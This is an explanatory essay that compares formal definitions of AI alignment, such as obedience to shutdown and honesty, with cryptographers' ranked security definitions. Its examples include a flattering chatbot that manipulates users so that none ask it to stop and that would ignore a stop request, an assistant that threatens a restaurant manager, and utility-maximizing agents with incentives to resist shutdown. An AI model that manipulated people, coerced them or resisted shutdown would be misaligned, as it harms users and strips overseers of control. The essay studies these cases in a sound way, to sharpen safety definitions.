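# Comparing formal definitions of AI alignment the way cryptographers compare security definitions

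## What alignment definitions and security definitions are

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or in line with what people value. Researchers have written mathematical definitions of several properties that an aligned system might have. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers. An honest system, in the simplest definition, states only what it believes. Impact measures quantify how much an agent's action changes the world. Cryptography, the study of schemes that protect information against an attacker, also has many definitions of "secure", and cryptographers have proved which of them imply which others. Nobody appears to have published such an ordering for the alignment properties taken together.

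The gap matters when we compare two proofs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent and proves that it is corrigible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that an AI predictor's accuracy and honesty imply a mathematical bound on safety. If one AI system is provably corrigible and another is provably honest, is one safer than the other, and does either property imply the other?

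Nayebi partly answers the part about safety. He proves that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent. Some corrigible policies leave people worse off on average, and some policies that benefit people are not corrigible, so a proof of corrigibility alone does not show that people benefit. His design is only suggestive about whether corrigibility brings honesty. It rewards truthful messages through a separate component with its own weight instead of deriving them from the agent's deference to humans, but this choice in one design does not prove whether truthfulness could have followed from deference anyway. A proof in either direction needs exact definitions, which are easier to illustrate with cryptography.

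### A security definition

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates cryptography's move to formal definitions to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy. Before then, people trusted a scheme because smart people had tried and failed to break it. The lecture slides *CS 594* (Block, 2026) summarize the older practice as a repeated cycle of constructing a scheme, breaking it and patching it.

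A definition starts with the type of object it applies to. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) defines an encryption scheme as three algorithms. Key generation takes a security parameter k (roughly, a number that sets how long the keys are) and produces a matching public key and secret key. Encryption takes the public key and a message and produces a ciphertext. It may be randomized, so the same message can give different ciphertexts. Decryption takes the secret key and a ciphertext and returns either a message or a symbol meaning "invalid". Correctness requires that, for every matching pair of keys and every message, decrypting an encryption of the message returns that message.

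None of this concerns secrecy, so a "scheme" that sends every message unchanged still meets the correctness requirement. Rogaway thinks this is right, and advises keeping an object's syntax separate from any measure of its quality. His example is a generator, meant to produce random-looking bits, that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros. It has the right inputs and outputs, so it counts as a generator, though a terrible one.

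Quality comes in with the adversary, which is any algorithm that tries to defeat the scheme. The attack model lists what the adversary may see and do. A security game combines that list with a rule for when the adversary wins. The standard game for secrecy asks the adversary to guess which of two messages lies behind a ciphertext:

1. A challenger, who runs the game, generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
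2. The adversary chooses two different messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. (Encryption does not aim to hide length.)
3. The challenger flips a fair coin b, encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the raw win rate is a poor score. Bellare and colleagues use the adversary's advantage, 2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an adversary that is always right. An adversary that is right three times in four has an advantage of ½. *Public Key Encryption* (Garg, 2026) instead uses the distance between the win probability and ½. This halves the numbers but doesn't change which schemes count as secure.

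Even this small game rules out every public-key scheme whose encryption is deterministic, meaning that a given message always produces the same ciphertext. The adversary holds the public key, so it can encrypt m₀ itself and compare the result with the ciphertext it received. It answers 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. By the correctness requirement, m₀ and m₁ cannot share a ciphertext, so the adversary is always right and its advantage is 1. The attack succeeds however hard the mathematics behind the scheme is, because it doesn't depend on how the scheme is built.

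Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would be too strict, because an adversary can guess keys at random and occasionally get lucky, and with unlimited time it can try them all. So the usual definition calls a scheme secure if every adversary that runs in polynomial time has only negligible advantage. A function ε(k) is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of k, meaning that for every constant c, ε(k) ≤ k⁻ᶜ for all sufficiently large k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰⁰ is not.

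A more practical alternative, concrete security, puts figures on the adversary's time and chance of success. Block gives the example of 2⁶⁰ processor cycles, which take about nine years on a single 4 GHz processor but took under a minute on the fastest supercomputer of 2023. Unlike a statement about polynomial time, such figures go out of date, but a polynomial-time statement alone doesn't help a user decide how long a key should be.

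Changing the attack model changes the definition. If the adversary may also obtain decryptions of other ciphertexts, it can win more easily, and fewer schemes meet the definition. Bellare and colleagues compared six definitions of this general kind.

### An alignment definition

Many alignment definitions draw on decision theory and causal modelling, so their components differ from those of security definitions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations, and a person who may or may not want to keep talking to it. The person has values that the chatbot cannot see directly. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person. The person then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "stop". The chatbot decides whether to comply, and S records what happens, with S = 0 for shutdown. The number U measures how well things turn out for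 the person.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for everything it may observe. One example is "never manipulate, and do whatever H asks". The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under that policy. Suppose the conversation has utility +1 for half of all users and −1 for the other half, and shutdown has utility 0. Under the example policy, the users who dislike the conversation ask to stop and get 0, so the expected utility is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½. A chatbot that never stops has an expected utility of ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0.

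Carey and Everitt call a policy "beneficial" if its expected utility is at least 0. With these numbers, the chatbot that never stops is also beneficial, so anyone who wants it to stop on request needs a definition that requires stopping.

Obedience to shutdown requests is hard to define formally because some requests are never made. A structural causal model gives each variable a function that computes its value from its causes and some random noise. A causal intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Observing that X = x, by contrast, only selects the cases where X happened to take that value. Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, which means that the chatbot is certain to shut down (S = 0) if an intervention sets the human's request to "stop" (H = 0).

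They contrast this with a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which requires only that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0: the chatbot never keeps running after a request to stop that arises in the ordinary course of things. Now imagine a chatbot so good at flattery that no user ever asks it to stop, and which would ignore the request if one came. H = 0 has probability zero, so the flatterer passes. Under do(H = 0) it fails. Obedience implies obedience on distribution, as Carey and Everitt note, and the flatterer shows that the reverse does not hold. (Their fuller property, shutdown instructability, adds conditions on the human and on the cost of stopping.)

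A definition of honesty also has to refer to the agent's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable given the agent's own beliefs, and truthfulness as saying what is true. A tester could in principle check obedience from outside, because its definition refers only to requests and shutdowns, but checking honesty requires knowing the agent's beliefs, which the developer may be unable to determine if nobody can interpret the system. Neither definition includes an adversary. To ask whether obedience implies honesty, we would first need a model in which the agent has both a stop button and beliefs that it reports.

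### Why there are rival definitions

Definitions of alignment vary partly because people want different things. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on competing technical priorities in alignment research, starts by observing that alignment is a relation in which one thing is aligned with another. Authors disagree about what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with.

Jha and her co-authors describe three ideals of alignment. Task Reliability requires a model to behave on particular tasks as its developers intend. Social Judiciousness requires the deployed system, in its real setting, to meet some outside moral or social standard. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as designed, and gets people addicted, meets the first ideal but fails the second. Takeover Avoidance concerns the goal that a very capable future AI would pursue, and the worry is that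 it would pursue something people would hate. So "aligned" may describe a model's behaviour, a whole deployment or a goal, depending on who is using the word.

Jha and colleagues also argue that the ideals compete. Their main example is work to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. From the standpoint of Social Judiciousness, this work looks like progress because the models spread less misinformation. Someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes models more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against their overseers. This objection is plausible, but Jha and colleagues don't measure the effect, and they list its size as a question for future research. They also grant that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once.

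They also make the stronger claim that the ideals are incompatible in the way that "red all over" and "green all over" are, but this doesn't follow from the hallucination example. If a step towards one ideal is sometimes a step away from another, the two trade off along that path. Showing that they are incompatible would require an argument that no system could ever meet both.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, divides alignment differently: by the aim (such as safety, ethics or law), by whose standards count, and by whether the outcome or the system's conduct is judged. Suppose an AI assistant books the right restaurant table for its owner's anniversary by threatening the shift manager. The owner gets the table they wanted, but the way the assistant got it is awful. The assistant would count as aligned under a definition based only on outcomes, but not under one that takes conduct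 into account.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) places the problem in the relationship between people and machines. It borrows from the economics of delegation, and locates misalignment in badly specified objectives or in one party knowing things that the other does not. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed "Aligned-PAC learning" in *Alignment via Generalization*. Its central question is whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets requirements it has never encountered. These papers define different things under one name, so it helps to ask how the definitions relate before asking which is best.

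### Three questions for any set of definitions

Given a set of definitions, one can ask which imply which, which survive composition, and which survive attempts to break them.

Bellare and colleagues define an implication from A to B as a proof that every scheme meeting A also meets B. They define a separation as a construction of a scheme that provably meets A and provably fails B, assuming that some scheme meets A at all. The scheme that proves a separation is its witness. Alignment authors often reason this way informally. Baum argues that a safe system need not be ethical, and his witness is an AI that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure. The AI never malfunctions, so it counts as safe under his definition. He also proposes that ethical systems are safe, but he calls this a practical regularity and not a conceptual necessity, so a cryptographer would not count it as an implication.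 It might become a conditional implication if someone stated the extra assumptions under which it holds.

Composition means running several systems together, or one inside another, and asking whether a property each has alone still holds. Rogaway recounts that cryptographers were slow to see this question. They had long had definitions of privacy and of authenticity, and assumed that anyone who wanted both could simply do both. But there are several ways to combine the mechanisms, and some of them fail. A definition of the combined goal appeared only around 2000. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released its own combined scheme, and Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He credits the definition, because it specified what an attack had to achieve.

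Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not generally compose". Individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and a well-behaved collective can still do damage once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of many AI agents got better at reaching their goals while becoming less aligned. But this claim is about alignment in general. Whether specific properties such as obedience or honesty are preserved under composition has to be worked out separately for each definition.

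An attack can target a system, to show that it fails a definition, or the definition itself. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare proposed a definition of session-key distribution, the task of giving two parties a shared temporary key. Another cryptographer, Charles Rackoff, produced an example showing that the definition was too weak for some uses of the key. Bellare and Rogaway traced the fault to a restriction on when the adversary could make one particular query, and dropping the restriction fixed it. The flattering chatbot is a similar attack on the definition of obedience "on distribution", because it satisfies the condition but would be unacceptable to anyone who wanted a working stop button.

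## How cryptographers rank security definitions

Definitions can imply one another only if they apply to the same kind of object. Bellare and colleagues met this condition by comparing only definitions for public-key encryption schemes. Following a suggestion from Moni Naor, they split each definition into the adversary's goal and an attack model. Two goals and three attack models gave them six definitions, and for every pair they proved either an implication or a separation.

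### Two goals and three attack models

In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the adversary can encrypt any message it likes. With public-key encryption, it needs only the public key to do this. The two other attack models add a decryption oracle, a black box that decrypts the ciphertexts an adversary submits. In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the adversary loses the oracle when it receives the challenge, the ciphertext it has to attack. Cryptographers also call this a "lunchtime attack" because it resembles someone using a colleague's computer while she is out at lunch. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), the adversary keeps the oracle to the end and can submit any ciphertext except the challenge.

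The first goal, indistinguishability (IND), comes from Goldwasser and Micali. It is the guessing game described earlier, in which the adversary has to tell which of two messages a ciphertext hides. To write the game in symbols, we split the adversary into a stage A₁ that acts before the challenge arrives and a stage A₂ that acts afterwards. Its advantage is then

Adv(k) = 2 · Pr[ (pk, sk) ← K(k); (m₀, m₁, s) ← A₁(pk); b ← {0, 1}; c ← E(pk, m_b) : A₂(m₀, m₁, s, c) = b ] − 1.

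The steps before the colon happen in order, and the equation after it is the condition for winning. K generates the public key pk and the secret key sk, E encrypts, and s is any information A₁ passes to A₂. Under CPA neither stage has the oracle, under CCA1 only A₁ has it, and under CCA2 both do. A scheme meets IND-CPA, IND-CCA1 or IND-CCA2 if Adv(k) is negligible for every polynomial-time adversary with the corresponding oracle access.

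An adversary can also do damage without learning a message. If companies submit encrypted bids in an auction, a rival who can turn an encryption of any bid into an encryption of that bid plus one dollar can outbid everyone without knowing the amounts. Non-malleability (NM), the second goal, rules this out. Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced it, and Bellare and colleagues gave it a simpler definition. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over messages of equal length. The challenger draws a message m from it, encrypts m and gives the adversary the ciphertext c. The adversary then outputs one or more new ciphertexts and a relation R meant to hold between m and their decryptions, such as "one dollar more than".

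Some relations hold by luck, so the adversary's advantage is a difference:

| Pr[R holds for m] − Pr[R holds for m̃] |

Here m̃ is drawn from the same distribution, independently of c. The adversary does not succeed by outputting c itself or a ciphertext that decrypts to "invalid". Combining this goal with the three attack models gives NM-CPA, NM-CCA1 and NM-CCA2.

### Proving an implication

For either goal, CCA2 security implies CCA1 security, which implies CPA security, because a scheme that withstands a more powerful adversary also withstands a weaker one.

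Non-malleability also implies indistinguishability under each attack model. An adversary that can tell which of two messages a ciphertext hides can flip every bit of that message and encrypt the result with the public key. The new ciphertext's content has a known relation to the hidden message, so the adversary has broken non-malleability.

The converse is harder to believe, since keeping a message secret seems to be a different matter from stopping people tampering with it. But under CCA2 the converse holds. The proof supposes that a scheme fails NM-CCA2, so that some adversary T can tamper with its ciphertexts, and uses T to build an adversary G that wins the guessing game:

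1. G runs T's first stage and obtains T's distribution over messages. It draws two messages, m₀ and m₁, from this distribution and submits them to the challenger.
2. G receives an encryption c of one of them and passes it to T.
3. T outputs a relation R and some new ciphertexts. If none of them is c, G can have the decryption oracle decrypt them all.
4. G checks whether R holds between m₀ and the decrypted messages. If it does, G answers 0. Otherwise, or if T cheated by copying c, G flips a coin.

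When T requests a decryption, G passes the request to the oracle. If c encrypts m₀, then R holds as often as T succeeds. If c encrypts m₁, then m₀ is an unrelated draw, and R holds only by chance. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so T's advantage is 0.8. When c encrypts m₀, G answers 0 with probability 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.95. When c encrypts m₁, G wrongly answers 0 with probability 0.1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.55. G's advantage is the difference, 0.4.

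G's advantage is exactly half of T's. If a scheme meets IND-CCA2, G's advantage must be negligible, so T's must be too, and the scheme meets NM-CCA2. The argument relies on the oracle in step 3, after the challenge arrives, so it doesn't work for CCA1 or CPA.

### Proving a separation

A failed proof doesn't show that an implication is false, because someone might find another proof. Bellare and colleagues showed that IND-CCA1 does not imply even NM-CPA, the weakest form of non-malleability, by constructing an encryption scheme that satisfies IND-CCA1 but not NM-CPA.

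The construction starts with any scheme that meets IND-CCA1 and keeps its keys but changes how it encrypts and decrypts. To encrypt a message m, the new scheme produces a pair (c₁, c₂), where c₁ is an encryption of m under the old scheme and c₂ is an encryption of m's complement, the string with every bit flipped. To decrypt a pair, it decrypts c₁ and ignores c₂.

An adversary can easily tamper with this scheme by swapping the two halves of a ciphertext. It chooses the uniform distribution over k-bit strings, receives (c₁, c₂), and returns (c₂, c₁). The swapped pair is a new ciphertext, because c₁ and c₂ encrypt different messages and so cannot be equal. It decrypts to the complement of m. The relation "is the complement of" therefore holds with probability 1 for m, but only with probability 2⁻ᵏ for an unrelated message. The adversary achieves an advantage of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ without a decryption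 oracle, so the new scheme fails NM-CPA.

We still have to show that the new scheme meets IND-CCA1. Let B be any polynomial-time adversary in the guessing game against it, with messages m₀ and m₁. Write p(i, j) for the probability that B answers 1 when c₁ encrypts mᵢ and c₂ encrypts the complement of mⱼ. In the real game i and j are always equal, and B's advantage is p(1,1) − p(0,0). The trick is to add and subtract p(1,0), which describes a mismatched pair that the scheme itself never produces:

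p(1,1) − p(0,0) = [p(1,1) − p(1,0)] + [p(1,0) − p(0,0)]

Only one component of the pair changes within each bracket, so each bracket measures how well B can detect a change in a single ciphertext of the old scheme.

Only c₂ changes between p(1,0) and p(1,1). We can turn B into an adversary against the old scheme. This adversary submits the complements of m₀ and m₁ as its two messages and receives a challenge c. It encrypts m₁ to make c₁, gives B the pair (c₁, c), and outputs B's answer. Its advantage equals p(1,1) − p(1,0), which is negligible because the old scheme meets IND-CCA1.

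Only c₁ changes in the difference p(1,0) − p(0,0). Here the new adversary submits m₀ and m₁ unchanged, uses its challenge as c₁, and encrypts the complement of m₀ to get c₂. Its advantage equals this difference, which is negligible for the same reason.

B may also ask for decryptions before its challenge arrives. The adversary we built can supply them by sending the first component of each pair to its own oracle. The sum of two negligible functions is negligible, so the new scheme meets IND-CCA1, which completes the separation.

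The same argument would have to fail under CCA2, because IND-CCA2 implies non-malleability. It fails because B could swap the two halves of its challenge pair and ask for the result to be decrypted. To answer, the adversary we built would have to decrypt its own challenge, which the rules forbid.

Two more separations also add a feature to a working scheme that is harmless under one definition but breaks it under the other. The first shows that NM-CPA does not imply IND-CCA1. Non-malleability prevents an adversary from slightly altering its challenge and learning from the decryption of the altered version, but the adversary could also learn something by decrypting a ciphertext unrelated to the challenge. Bellare and colleagues first considered a scheme in which one special string "decrypts" to the secret key. This obviously fails IND-CCA1, but they could not prove that it stays non-malleable,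 so they added a step. The public key contains a random string u, and submitting u (with a marker bit) to the decryption oracle returns a second random string v. Submitting v returns the secret key. An adversary with the oracle needs two queries to get the key, while an adversary without it has to guess v and succeeds with probability of about 2⁻ᵏ per guess.

The last witness is a scheme that meets NM-CCA1 but fails NM-CCA2. Its decryption algorithm will issue a secret tag for any ciphertext, and it treats a ciphertext with the correct tag attached as a new ciphertext for the same message. An adversary that can still query the decryption oracle after receiving the challenge can request the challenge's tag and attach it, producing a new ciphertext for the same message. An adversary that loses the oracle before then can't do this, because it doesn't yet know which ciphertext to ask about.

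Nobody would deploy any of these schemes, but that doesn't undermine the separations, which concern what we can conclude from a proof. The swapping attack shows that a proof of IND-CCA1 is not enough to establish that a scheme is non-malleable. It doesn't show whether the schemes people use are malleable, and someone would have to examine those schemes to find out.

A witness may separate two notions under only one version of a definition. For their first separation, Bellare and colleagues could have used a simpler scheme that appends a meaningless random bit to each ciphertext. Flipping the bit gives a new ciphertext for the same message, which counts as tampering under their definition but not under the original one by Dolev, Dwork and Naor. Bellare and colleagues therefore chose the more complicated pair of ciphertexts, which separates the notions under both definitions.

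### The finished graph

Imagine the six definitions in two rows, with non-malleability above indistinguishability, and the attack models CPA, CCA1 and CCA2 from left to right. In each row, arrows run leftwards from CCA2 to CCA1 and from CCA1 to CPA. In each column, an arrow runs down from NM to IND. One more arrow runs up, from IND-CCA2 to NM-CCA2. That makes eight arrows, and following them gives every implication:

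| Definition | Other definitions it implies |
|---|---|
| IND-CCA2 | all five |
| NM-CCA2 | all five |
| NM-CCA1 | NM-CPA, IND-CCA1, IND-CPA |
| NM-CPA | IND-CPA |
| IND-CCA1 | IND-CPA |
| IND-CPA | none |

There are 30 ordered pairs of definitions. The table lists 15 implications, so settling the other pairs requires 15 separations, but Bellare and colleagues had to construct only three witnesses. The other separations follow from combining these with the implications. For example, NM-CPA implies IND-CPA, so if IND-CPA implied IND-CCA1, then NM-CPA would also imply IND-CCA1, and the witness with the strings u and v shows that it doesn't. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs, so one definition implies another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

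The position of IND-CCA2 at the top is useful in practice because a scheme proven to meet it also meets the other five definitions. Cramer and Shoup had recently proved that an efficient scheme of theirs meets IND-CCA2, and the graph showed that it was also non-malleable. Bellare and colleagues saw IND-CCA2's position as support for treating adaptive attack as the "right" kind of chosen-ciphertext attack, and suggested that "CCA" should mean CCA2 in future.

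They also consider the objection that CCA2 seems artificial because the adversary can decrypt every ciphertext except the one it is attacking. They reply that key-exchange protocols effectively create this situation, and that people shouldn't read the game too literally, since its purpose is to identify schemes that designers can safely build into larger systems. They also point to Bleichenbacher's discovery that a popular scheme, RSA PKCS #1, failed even IND-CCA1, which caused problems in a widely used protocol.

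These practical reasons matter more than a definition's position in the graph, because a definition is only ever at the top of the set someone chose to compare. The same paper includes a stronger definition, plaintext awareness, under which an adversary cannot produce a ciphertext without "knowing" the message inside. Plaintext awareness implies IND-CCA2, but the reverse fails. The witness is an IND-CCA2 scheme whose public key includes an encryption of a random string, which anyone can copy without knowing its content. But Bellare and colleagues note that, as they define it, a scheme can achieve plaintext awareness only in the random-oracle model, an idealised setting where everyone can consult a shared random function. Its greater strength is therefore a poor reason to prefer it for schemes that must be secure outside that model.

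### Equivalent definitions

IND-CCA2 and NM-CCA2 imply each other, so they are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same schemes meet both. The classic example of equivalence is an older pair of secrecy definitions, indistinguishability and semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced and proved equivalent under chosen-plaintext attack. Semantic security requires that a ciphertext not help an adversary work out anything about the message, such as its first letter or whether it mentions money.

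Bagherzandi, Mohajeri and Salmasizadeh, in *Relations between semantic security and indistinguishability*, give a short proof that covers all three attack models. They represent a piece of information about a message as a function f, and the adversary tries to output a function together with its correct value. If an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart, it can compute the function that equals 0 on m₀ and 1 on m₁, so it has learned something about the message. Conversely, if an adversary can extract information, a guesser can use it to tell encryptions apart. The guesser draws two messages, obtains an encryption of one of them, and has the adversary output f and a value v. If exactly one of the messages satisfies f(m) = v, the guesser picks that one, and otherwise it flips a coin. The guesser's advantage equals the original adversary's.

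Bagherzandi and colleagues describe semantic security as the direct expression of privacy, but it offers no method for evaluating a scheme. Indistinguishability is a rather artificial goal, but it is much easier to work with in proofs. Because the two definitions are equivalent, we can prove that a scheme satisfies indistinguishability and conclude that it is also semantically secure.

### Implications with conditions

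Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, found implications whose strength depends on a number. A hash function turns an input into a fixed-length output, which is usually much shorter. It is preimage resistant if it is hard to find an input that produces a given output. It is second-preimage resistant if, given an input, it is hard to find a different input with the same output. It is collision resistant if it is hard to find any two different inputs with the same output.

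These descriptions leave details open. Rogaway and Shrimpton treat a hash function as one member of a family, selected by a key. A definition can require security for a random key or for every key. The same choice applies to the input or output that the adversary receives as its challenge. The sensible combinations give three definitions of preimage resistance, three of second-preimage resistance and one of collision resistance.

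The details of a definition affect even basic claims. A leading handbook stated as fact that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance. Rogaway and Shrimpton showed that this is true for two of the three versions of second-preimage resistance and false for the one that requires security under every key. Their counterexample is a collision-resistant hash family altered so that every input hashes to zeros under one particular key. A random key will almost never be that one, so the family remains collision resistant, but it isn't second-preimage resistant under every key.

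Does second-preimage resistance imply preimage resistance? Suppose that inputs have m bits and outputs have n bits. For the versions with a random key and a random challenge, the proof gives

(advantage at finding preimages) ≤ 2 · (advantage at finding second preimages) + 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where the second adversary has slightly more running time. The proof hashes a random input x and gives the output to an algorithm that finds preimages. Whenever the algorithm succeeds, it returns an input x′ with the same hash. If several inputs share that hash, the algorithm cannot tell which one we started from, so x′ differs from x at least half the time, and we have found a second preimage. The proof gets nothing from an x that shares its hash with no other input. There are only 2ⁿ possible outputs, so at most 2ⁿ of the 2ᵐ inputs can be like this, which accounts for the term 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

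For a function that compresses 256 bits to 128, the extra term is 2⁻¹²⁸, small enough to ignore. If the function doesn't compress at all, the term is 1 and the inequality is useless. No better proof could fix this, because the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a counterexample. No two inputs share an output, so nobody can find a second preimage, but anyone can find a preimage by copying the output.

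Rogaway and Shrimpton call such results "provisional" implications. They let the reader decide whether this one is an implication with a technical condition or no implication. Here it counts as a conditional implication, and for a hash function that compresses heavily it is as good as an ordinary one.

Cryptographers also restrict which counterexamples count when they test whether one definition implies another. The counterexamples can be artificial, since "there is no need for the examples to look natural", but they must work for input and output lengths fixed in advance. A designer with a 160-bit hash function learns little from a counterexample that works only with 161 bits.

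In their map, no single definition implies all the others. Three of the seven are not implied by any other definition: collision resistance, second-preimage resistance for every key, and preimage resistance for every output. A designer who needed all seven properties would have to prove these three separately.

### Incomparable definitions and endless hierarchies

Two definitions are incomparable if neither implies the other. The encryption graph contains one such pair, NM-CPA and IND-CCA1. Incomparability can go unnoticed when researchers write their attack models separately, as happened in research on key exchange, in which two parties agree on a shared secret key over a network. *Examining Indistinguishability-Based Proof Models for Key Establishment Protocols* (Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock, 2005) compared several of these models pair by pair and supported each relation with a proof or a counterexample.

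Cas Cremers compared one of these models, CK, with two newer ones, CK-HMQV and eCK, in *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009), and returned to them in *Examining indistinguishability-based security models for key exchange protocols* (2011). The models differ partly in what an adversary can steal during a run of the protocol. A "Session-state Reveal" query gives the adversary a party's internal state, while eCK's "Ephemeral Key Reveal" gives it the temporary secret key for that run. Cremers showed that Session-state Reveal is stronger, although several papers had claimed that the eCK query was at least as strong. The NAXOS protocol, for example, no longer meets its security requirements if the eCK adversary may also use Session-state Reveal.

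Neither CK nor eCK ranks above the other, because each of the three models covers attacks that the others leave out. A proof in one model therefore can't replace a proof in another, and "provably secure" means little until the reader knows which model the proof uses. The comparison also exposed several previously unreported errors in published security proofs. Researchers are still studying how to write these models, and *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-Based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols* (2025) sets out the consequences of different approaches.

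Attack models can also be divided more finely by counting decryption queries, as Phan and Pointcheval (2004) did in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*. In their (i, j)-IND, the adversary may make at most i queries before the challenge and j after it, so (0, 0)-IND is ordinary IND-CPA. Raising either number gives a definition at least as strong. They proved that, if IND-CCA2 schemes exist, there are no other implications between these definitions. For example, (1, 0)-IND and (0, 1000)-IND are incomparable, because one query before the challenge can break a scheme that withstands a thousand after it, and vice versa.

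The result is an infinite grid in which every step changes the level of security. The graph of six definitions is therefore complete for those six, but it leaves out other levels. Most of the extra levels are of little use for choosing a scheme, because few users could promise that an attacker will obtain five decryptions and never a sixth.

### A ranking from 2026

Cryptographers still use this method when a new kind of scheme has several definitions. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) applies it to single-decryptor encryption, in which the decryption key is a quantum state designed so that its owner cannot turn it into two working keys. A television company might use this to stop subscribers from sharing their keys. In the security game, an adversary receives one key and divides it between two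 accomplices, who cannot communicate afterwards. The adversary wins if both accomplices can decrypt.

"Both can decrypt" had seven earlier definitions. Independent-challenge security gives each accomplice a separate ciphertext, and each must guess which of two messages it hides. Identical-challenge security gives both the same ciphertext, as if they were viewers of one broadcast. "Search" definitions require the accomplices to recover an entire random message.

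Behera and colleagues proved that independent-challenge security does not imply identical-challenge security in the guessing game, refuting a conjecture that had circulated among researchers. To separate a search definition from a guessing definition, they used a witness much like those from 1998. The witness is a secure scheme with one extra message bit, which is sent unencrypted. Recovering the whole message is still hard because the rest of it is encrypted. But if the adversary picks two messages that differ only in the extra bit, both accomplices can read the answer from the ciphertext.

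They then proposed a new definition and proved that it implies all seven earlier ones. In its game, the adversary chooses whether the accomplices receive the same ciphertexts or separate ones. With separate ciphertexts, the two hidden bits can be correlated in any way, as long as each bit on its own is a fair coin flip. Unlike plaintext awareness, the definition doesn't need a random oracle. They also constructed a scheme that meets it under assumptions used in earlier work. They credit discussions with the AI model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol for help in finding the definition.

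Behera and colleagues leave open whether one of the older definitions, a variant called CPA⁺, implies another, identical-challenge security. In the CPA⁺ game, each accomplice receives a separate ciphertext, and the adversary wins if the two guesses are both right or both wrong.

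## Definitions of safe shutdown and what has been proved between them

In alignment, research on shutting down AI systems comes closest to the cryptographers' graphs. Carey and Everitt state several definitions for one causal model and prove relations between them. They started from an older account of corrigibility that consists of two lists.

### Two lists from 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worried about agents that maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. For almost any such function, the agent can score higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals. They give four informal criteria that a corrigible agent must meet at a minimum:

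1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

To get something they could study mathematically, they narrowed the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five formal desiderata:

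1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The lists overlap, but the informal one includes repairing a broken button, which the formal one omits, and the formal one adds a fifth desideratum that requires useful work. Without it, an agent that sat idle until someone pressed the button would be a trivial satisfier, meaning that it would meet a safety definition by doing nothing useful. The formal list applies only to agents that maximize a utility function, while the informal one could apply to any system.

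Soares and colleagues knew of no U that met all five desiderata, and they noticed a tension between the last two. Keeping successors stoppable takes time and effort that an agent devoted to U_N would rather put into maximizing U_N. The agent should limit that effort, because otherwise it might use up valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

### The shutdown problem as a causal model

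Carey and Everitt define their terms by what an agent does and what follows from it, so they don't need to assume that it maximizes anything. In their shutdown problem, the AI makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and influence runs along a chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the AI does before the human's request H, and D₂ is its response to that request. As in the chatbot example, H = 0 is a request to stop, S = 0 means shutdown and U is the human's utility. The model has only one request, but the paper treats the model as a snapshot of a longer interaction in which the AI could shut down at any moment.

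Because D₂ and S are separate variables, the model can represent an AI that decides to shut down but fails to. S = 0 requires any subagents to shut down too, so an AI that used D₁ to build subagents that ignore commands may be unable to achieve it. The model also covers the case where a human pulls the plug, in which D₂ has no effect on S.

The model assumes we know what shutdown is, but defining it is harder than it looks. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI partway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would require parts of the AI to keep running for hours or days.

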